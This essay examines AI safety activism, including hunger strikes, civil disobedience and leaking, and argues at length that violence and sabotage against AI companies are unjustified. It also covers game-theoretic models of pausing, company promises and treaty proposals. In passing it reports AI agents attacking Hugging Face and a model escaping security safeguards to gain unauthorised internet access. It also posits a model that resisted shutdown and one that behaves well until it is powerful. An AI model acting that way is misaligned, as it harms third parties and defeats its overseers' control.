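In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his own outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025), Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt development if other companies did the same. This demand was fairly reasonable, because a company could agree to it without letting its rivals get ahead. Trazzi stopped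 on medical advice after he fainted. Reichstadter lasted 30 days, and neither company responded.

Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026 over the use of AI to improve AI. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he listed eight conditions and promised to stop if any one of them was met. Anthropic could meet one of them, warning its users that AI might kill everyone, without a treaty or cooperation from rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* says he told reporters it would be "bad press" for the company if he had to go more than 40 days. The usual reply is that if one company stops using AI to improve AI, another will carry on. Callender answers that Anthropic should spend its money lobbying for a treaty between the United States and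 China.

Fasting on a pavement usually breaks no law, and the striker harms mainly himself. But he also puts pressure on people who didn't ask him to starve, and the pressure works whether or not he is right. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, one participant argued that Reichstadter's protest would do little good, was hurting him, and might encourage others to copy him. Another replied that people in the movement dismiss such protests too quickly, and put the chance that large non-violent protests work at about 90%, though that estimate is weak evidence about a hunger strike by one man. On LessWrong, where the post also appeared, a supporter argued for choosing Anthropic because many of its employees care about safety, so a starving man at the entrance might start an argument among them.

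Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, describes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates express about the danger and their openness to drastic measures. Some insiders are blunter. Alistair, in *Alistair's Shortform*, asks why people who see the danger aren't taking direct action, including civil disobedience. Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, complains in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* of a "serious courage problem" in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Someone can share her complaint without wanting anyone to break the law. She says she doesn't blame people for having a different strategy, but is disappointed by their fear.

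People who expect extinction but stick to writing papers and letters are inconsistent only if they also believe that lawbreaking is permissible and would help more than whatever else they could do with the time. Similarly, a person can believe that she has a deadly disease and still refuse a treatment that she thinks won't work. Many people in AI safety doubt that lawbreaking would help more than their other options. A researcher who advises legislators may lose their trust if she is arrested, whereas a retired teacher has less influence to lose.

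Still, people are good at finding strategic reasons for what they would rather do anyway. If a man agrees that a blockade would help and is free that day, but stays at home because his colleagues might laugh at him, his reason isn't strategic. One way for him to check whether his objection is to breaking the law is to ask whether he would also stay at home if the protest were legal.

### Why the case for violence fails

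If people who expect a technology to cause human extinction had to do anything that might help prevent it, they would have to use violence too. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk from AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that burning down a chief executive's house might seem the lesser of two evils to someone who thinks superintelligence will kill everyone. The suspect had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat group, but PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

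The reasoning deserves an answer because many peaceful people share its premises. Most philosophers think that force, even lethal force, is sometimes permissible against someone who wrongly threatens other people's lives. They usually set four conditions. The target must be liable, meaning that through his own conduct he has lost his normal claim not to be harmed. The force must be necessary, meaning that no gentler method would work. The harm it does must be proportionate to the harm it would prevent, and it must have a reasonable chance of success.

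Even if violence is proportionate, it isn't justified, because it fails all the other requirements. A defender of violence will emphasise proportionality because, if the risk of extinction is 10%, the expected death toll is 800 million, and almost any harm looks small beside that.

Someone who kills a chief executive to stop a dangerous technology has no reasonable prospect of success. The board would appoint a replacement, the engineers would keep their knowledge, and rival companies would carry on. Because the killing would leave the danger unchanged, it would not count as defending anyone.

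Violence could also make extinction more likely, so he can't defend it just by answering that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction is worth taking. Frightened companies might hide their work, governments might treat peaceful campaigners as suspects, and employees who share the campaigners' fears might stop saying so. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a two-in-a-million chance of causing it by wrecking support for a treaty. With eight billion people alive, the expected result would be 8,000 more deaths, besides those of the attack's victims. Higher stakes increase the harm of a mistake as much as the benefit of success, so they don't justify an attack that is more likely to cause extinction than to prevent it.

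Violence isn't necessary either. Campaigners have nonviolent methods that are far more likely to succeed, such as elections, lawsuits, strikes and treaties. Most of the public also agrees with them about the pace of AI, and a murder would quickly lose them that support.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that a person can be liable to harm if he is morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if he isn't much to blame for it. His example is a careful driver whose car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. An AI executive who sincerely believes that he is making the world safer might be in the driver's position if he is wrong. But on McMahan's view, people are liable only to harm that helps to avert the threat. Since an attack on the executive would protect nobody, he isn't liable to it. His family, guards and neighbours aren't liable either. Anyone who set fire to his house would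 impose a risk of death on all of them without their consent, which is what the attacker accuses the company of doing.

The argument would also justify violence by the other side. Someone who believes a one-year pause would let 60 million patients die could use the same reasoning to defend attacking the senators who propose it. Both sides would be sincere, and neither would have to convince anyone else before acting. Because of the unilateralist's curse, those who acted would tend to be the most mistaken.

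Sabotage is less serious than violence against people, since a machine has no right to life. But damaging property to stop a technology is justified only if it is necessary and has a good prospect of success, and a company that loses one building can rent another. Saboteurs also can't be sure they will harm only property, since a guard may be inside, and a data centre that trains AI may also store a hospital's records. If they work in secret, they deny a court the chance to judge what they did and stop them if they were wrong. The six health workers who cracked a bank's windows gave a court that chance by acting in daylight and waiting for the police.

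### Disobedience that isn't civil

Secrecy isn't always a sign of bad faith, however. The Americans who helped enslaved people escape on the Underground Railroad broke the law secretly. They weren't appealing to the slaveholders' sense of justice, and if they had acted openly, the fugitives would have been sent back. Delmas calls such acts uncivil disobedience, her term for lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, anonymous, offensive or destructive. She argues that her four grounds can sometimes justify it or even make it a duty.

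Her limits are stricter than the name suggests. Resisters must respect other people's interests, especially their lives and safety, and must choose the least harmful method that would achieve a legitimate aim. These limits rule out attacking an executive's house. Her examples of resisters include Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about American surveillance, and the people behind the Panama Papers, which exposed how the rich hide money abroad.

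Sevel, reviewing Delmas, is unpersuaded. He complains that she pronounces on dozens of complicated cases, from riots in French suburbs to cyberattacks on PayPal, without examining any of them closely. He attributes her confidence to an idea she takes from the economist Amartya Sen, that it is easier to recognise injustice than to say what justice is. He thinks the idea may work as political rhetoric but has little to recommend it as a general principle.

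Sevel's last objection matters more for AI than for most of Delmas's cases. It takes much more argument to show that an AI company wrongs people who may never be harmed than it took to see that slavery was wrong. A resister who is less sure of the injustice should be more willing to let others check her judgment, which is difficult if she acts in secret.

Leaking can be an exception. Suppose an engineer finds that her company has hidden a test in which its new model resisted being shut down. She has reported it internally without result, and no law protects her if she tells the public. If she sends the test results anonymously to a journalist, she breaks her contract and perhaps the law, and she evades punishment. But she hurts nobody physically, and she gives the public facts it needs to decide for itself. Other experts can also check whether she has misread the results. She couldn't defend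 leaking the model itself this way, because anyone could then run it and the leak would be irreversible.

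## Individual action compared with institutional change

An engineer who leaks a hidden test result can tell the public what one company has built, but she can't inspect a rival's computers, fine a company for breaking a promise, or stop a laboratory in another country. A regulator can inspect and fine companies, a treaty can apply across borders, and both can outlast the people who campaigned for them.

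In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. No individual or company has this ability alone.

### Stopping together and stopping alone

Imagine two AI companies, A and B, that both think hurried development is dangerous. Each must decide whether to hold back or race. The invented numbers below rate each result for each company, and higher is better.

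| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose two rival companies could each build a dangerous system, and both do best if both hold back. A company that holds back alone does worst, because its rival builds the system anyway and takes its customers. This is an assurance problem, in which each company will hold back if it is sure the other will, and race if it is sure the other won't.

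Usually A can't be sure what B will do. If A thinks B has a chance *p* of holding back, then holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. A should therefore hold back only if *p* is more than two thirds. Restraint is harder to justify when there are more rivals, since one racer may be enough to spoil everyone else's restraint. If each of five rivals has an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

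A prisoner's dilemma looks similar but is harder to solve. Suppose that racing against a rival who holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would dominate the world economy. Whatever B does, A now does better by racing, since 5 beats 4 and 2 beats 0. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 4 by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

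Verification can be enough to solve an assurance problem. It makes A more confident that B will hold back, and it limits A's loss if B doesn't. If inspectors would discover within weeks that B was still working, A could resume work before falling far behind, so A's payoff from holding back alone might be 1.5 instead of 0. With the other payoffs unchanged, A then needs only a one-in-three chance that B will hold back to make holding back worthwhile.

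In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody must also punish the company that races. A fine of 3 that inspectors impose half the time costs a racing company 1.5 on average.

| Average penalty for racing | Value of racing if the rival holds back | Value of racing if the rival races | When A should hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | Never |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | If it is more than half sure of B |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | Always |

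A modest penalty for defecting turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, in which each party does best to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same. A larger penalty removes the need for trust. No engineer or voter can impose such a penalty alone, which is probably the best reason to think that individuals should push for laws.

It is hard to say whether the AI companies face an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma, because it depends on how much they want to win. If a company's leaders believe that a race could kill them too, they face an assurance problem. If they think they could win safely, or that the profits are worth the danger, the situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A freeze also hurts the company in front less than it hurts one that still hopes to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the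 race when its chief executive called for a slower one.

States can face either problem too. A government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting military superiority has a reason to cheat on any treaty, but one that expects to lose control of the system has much less. Campaigners and scientists can therefore reduce the incentive to cheat by persuading officials that nobody can win such a race, even before any inspectors are in place.

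Companies that want to cooperate also face competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter AI companies even from cooperation that would clearly make people safer. Only a government can remove that fear.

### What the promises of 2026 bind anyone to do

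Anthropic once promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate, even if its competitors didn't pause. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The payoff table makes the decision easy to understand. The decision also shows that the promise gave the public little protection, since the company could remove it.

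In June, according to Lawfare, Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. That is a sensible promise in an assurance problem, but it requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody can verify what the others are doing. A critical blogger argues in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic will never have to keep the promise because at least one rival will always refuse.

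OpenAI has twice paused some of its work. In August, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, as Axios reported. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. These pauses are evidence against the claim that a leading company can't stop even briefly. But each followed an accident, and OpenAI decided for itself how long to wait. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains of the "real competitive cost" of the September pause and describes an assurance problem, saying that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

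Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even this promise has run into trouble, because companies have trade secrets to protect and aren't giving evaluators the full access they offered.

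Later that month President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. It also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own auditor.

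None of the four layers requires a company to slow down. Breaking a public promise still harms a company, because staff may leave and journalists may notice, but only if somebody outside the company finds out.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also said it would wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it to make future models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller experiments continue and will make up for part of the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

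The delay may also have hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy them that day anyway.

Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls for a law with five elements, including mandatory audits and embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that regulators could also block training or deployment if safeguards hadn't kept up with a model's abilities. The law would impose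 penalties that the companies can't impose on one another. By early December it was still a proposal, as was the Sanders-Casar bill, which would go much further.

Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. That concern is a reason only against stopping alone, and thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

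### A treaty between the United States and China

Many campaigners, including the hunger striker Elliot Callender, want the United States and China to sign a treaty. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) asks governments to act without waiting for another warning. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute welcomes world leaders' calls at the United Nations for a slower pace but says the situation requires practical solutions.

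The two governments have agreed to much less. In September the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China, along with further talks. A hotline may prevent a misunderstanding, but it doesn't oblige either government to stop anything. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that both have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

The history of nuclear testing shows how much a ban can depend on inspection. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. They left underground tests legal because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven a year to tell small explosions from earthquakes, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three.

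An expert told CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the arms treaties of the Cold War. One reason may be that a training run gives off no fallout. But training needs enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. In October more than two dozen researchers proposed using this dependence on chips to enforce a pause of perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and make "inference-only" chips instead, which can run existing models but are of little use for training. One of the researchers, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that these chips could also block any model that hadn't passed approved tests.

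Unlike a promise, this proposal wouldn't require either government to trust the other's intentions about chips that can't train a model. People could also keep the chatbots they have, so fewer of them would have a reason to oppose it. Its main weakness is that companies already own a huge number of chips that can train models, which a treaty would need to count and monitor. Over ten years, better methods might also let someone train a dangerous model with fewer of these chips.

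### Whether states are already breaking the law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, without the need for a new treaty. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that now extends beyond the environment to other threats to humanity. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. On their reading, a government couldn't excuse inaction by saying that experts disagree about how likely extinction is.

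The United Nations Human Rights Committee gives them some support. It said in 2018 that a state can violate the right to life by failing to deal with a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. This is close to premise 2 because it treats exposing people to danger as a wrong in itself. The committee's comments carry weight but don't bind governments.

Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still argue about what the precautionary principle requires, and the United States has long resisted treating it as binding law. The main treaty protecting the right to life is also hard to apply to the two countries that matter most. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but claims it owes the treaty's duties only to people on its own territory, which would leave out the Kenyan farmer.

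Even a clear duty to regulate might require very little. A government could pass a law on reporting accidents and say that it had taken reasonable measures. Legal duties can also go unenforced. In 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously said that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude the negotiations. Thirty years later, nine states still have nuclear weapons. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, took some of those states to the court, which dismissed the cases in 2016 without deciding whether the states had broken the law.

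A legal duty still helps citizens hold their own government to it. The Urgenda Foundation and nearly 900 Dutch people sued the Netherlands over climate change, relying partly on the right to life. In 2019 the country's supreme court ordered the government to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. A similar lawsuit over AI would be harder to win, because judges would have to assess a danger that experts dispute, and a Dutch court can't give orders to a company in San Francisco.

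### Whether promoting institutions is a person's main duty

If only institutions can solve the problem, perhaps a person's main duty is to help create them. The political philosopher Simon Caney has argued for something like this about climate change. He distinguishes the responsibility to cut one's own emissions from the responsibility to make sure that other people and companies cut theirs. The second responsibility falls on those with the power to compel, persuade or enable others to act. On his view, an official who drafts a strict emissions law may do far more of what morality requires of her than one who cycles to work.

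Elizabeth Cripps reaches a similar conclusion in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013). She distinguishes promoting collective action from "mimicking" it, which means doing now what a fair collective scheme would require of each person. Cripps thinks promoting should usually come first, because mimicking may achieve very little without the scheme in place. Applied to AI, this suggests that a worried person should spend an evening writing to legislators rather than removing AI from her phone.

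In *Climate Matters* (2012), John Broome looks mainly to governments to stop climate change, but he argues that each person also has a duty of justice not to harm others by their own emissions. People can fulfil this duty by offsetting, which means paying someone else to prevent as much carbon dioxide as they emit. Nobody sells an equivalent offset for extinction risk, and an AI researcher who donates to a safety group can't measure how much danger they have added or removed. Broome's reasoning therefore supports refusing the work over trying to offset the risk.

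The advice to put politics first therefore suits the farmer much better than the engineer. An engineer who builds a dangerous system doesn't escape his duty by campaigning in his spare time for a law against it, although his campaigning may well do more good than his resignation. Freiman's dilemma also remains a problem for anyone who says that private restraint is pointless but a single vote is not.

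People's private choices can also affect how well they persuade others. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber found in 2016 that Americans were less willing to follow a climate researcher's advice about saving energy if they learned that the researcher used a lot of it at home. Someone who calls AI a threat to humanity while investing in the companies that build it may be less persuasive for the same reason.

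Some private choices influence institutions directly. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in them. He has an obvious interest in believing this, and thezvi worries that candidates may just say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. But a skilled applicant who asks several companies whether outside inspectors can stop a training run sends each a message that a customer couldn't.

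The more troubling objection is that institutions can make the danger worse. Governments, not private companies, built the nuclear arsenals. A public agency with the power to close an AI laboratory may also have the power to take it over and race other countries to develop AI. Rawls's duty is to support just institutions, so campaigners have to care about an agency's purpose and whom it answers to, as well as whether it exists.

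### What public pressure has achieved

This advice assumes that citizens can influence institutions. The campaign against nuclear testing is an encouraging precedent. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific covered a Japanese fishing boat in radioactive ash. Its 23 crew became ill, and one of them died that September. Public fear of fallout grew. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day strike for peace. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing for almost three years from late 1958, and in August 1963 they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the US Senate approved by 80 votes to 19.

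Lawrence Wittner's *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, a history based on government archives and peace groups' papers, gives the movement much of the credit. Its best evidence is that officials worried in private about public opinion while denying in public that it affected them. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and campaigner, also carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

But nobody can be sure what would have happened without the protests. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, who also hoped to make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. The treaty's success was also limited. It greatly reduced fallout, which the public had feared most, but the superpowers then carried out more tests underground than they had before 1963.

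Soviet citizens couldn't campaign freely, but their government still signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design Soviet hydrogen bombs, later recalled urging his superiors in 1962 to accept a ban on all but underground tests. Chinese citizens can't easily march for an AI treaty either, but foreign scientists can talk to Chinese scientists, who can talk to officials.

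For *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth later noticed that almost no campaign had failed once 3.5% of the population was actively taking part, or about 12 million people in the United States.

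Activists often quote the 3.5% figure, but it may not apply to AI. A dictator falls when soldiers and officials stop obeying him, whereas a company can keep training a model as long as it has staff, chips and electricity. Most of the campaigns studied also had to win in only one country. The figure may also partly reflect people joining a movement when it already looks likely to win. Chenoweth has since identified exceptions, and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded much less often after 2010. The finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones probably applies to AI better than the percentages, because violence frightens away the ordinary people whom any large movement needs.

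Several studies have tested how milder disruption affects support. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported in 2020 that when people read about extreme protests, such as blocking traffic, they identified less with the protesters and became less supportive of the cause. But a radical group can make a moderate one look reasonable. In two online experiments with 2,772 Americans, published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg described a moderate group to every participant and varied the description of a second group in the same movement. People supported the moderates more when the second group used radical tactics. Radical demands without radical tactics had no such effect.

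A British survey found something similar outside the laboratory. Researchers questioned more than 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and rose more among people who had become more aware of the disruption. The change was small, and the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the disruption.

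These results are consistent if radicals lose support for themselves while gaining it for moderates. PauseAI might then benefit from Stop AI's blockades without approving of them. But the studies measured what people told researchers soon after hearing about a protest, which is very different from how a legislator votes on a treaty. None of the studies tested whether a blockade makes voters care more about something they already agree with, which is what AI campaigners need.

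### Accidents or lost jobs

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that ordinary campaigning will ever be enough to get AI banned. They argue that the best opportunity may come after an AI accident frightens the public, and that campaigners should put more effort into using accidents to win policy changes. They also suggest that preventing small accidents could backfire by leaving people complacent. The movement for a nuclear test ban grew after the fishing crew was poisoned, which gives their argument some support.

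The Oslo philosophers Sterri and Peder Skjelbred object in *Automation and Its Discontents* that this strategy depends on an accident of just the right size. If a malfunction kills a few people, companies can call it a glitch that they have fixed. If it is much worse, it may be too late to regain control. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was powerful enough that it no longer had to. Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that anyone may raise the chance of serious harm now to win support for a ban that might not come.

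Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use anger about unemployment. If AI replaces workers quickly in many countries, unions and small businesses might join people who fear extinction in demanding a worldwide ban on research into more powerful systems. The shock would have to be sudden, because when jobs disappear gradually, workers tend to blame themselves. They therefore suggest that people worried about extinction might, for a while, have reason to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects.

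Cappelen and colleagues reply that they proposed making use of accidents that happen, not causing them. They know of no good example of labour unrest permanently banning automation. The Luddites, English textile workers who attacked machines in the early nineteenth century, failed to stop them. The closest example is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest also tends to stay within borders, so angry American workers would have little influence on Chinese policy. And the more a country's businesses depend on AI, the harder AI becomes to give up.

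The events of 2026 give the accident strategy limited support. Amodei named the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for his September essay, and the White House accord came two months after the attack became public. But the attack killed nobody, and it led to voluntary promises instead of a ban. Campaigners who had already drafted a bill and found sponsors for it would have been better placed to use those two months.

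A deeper flaw in the plan to speed up job losses is that it would deliberately impose hardship on millions of workers who hadn't agreed to it, for a benefit that might never arrive. Campaigners make much the same complaint about the AI companies. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan is ethically dubious and might fail if people found out about it. They reply that society generally lets firms replace workers with machines. But a firm that does so for profit isn't trying to make the workers desperate.

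Campaigners could work with unions without any of this. A woman who fears for her job and a father who fears for his children's lives can support the same law and tell each other why. The alliance might still end later if the union accepts retraining and a share of the profits while the machines keep getting more powerful.
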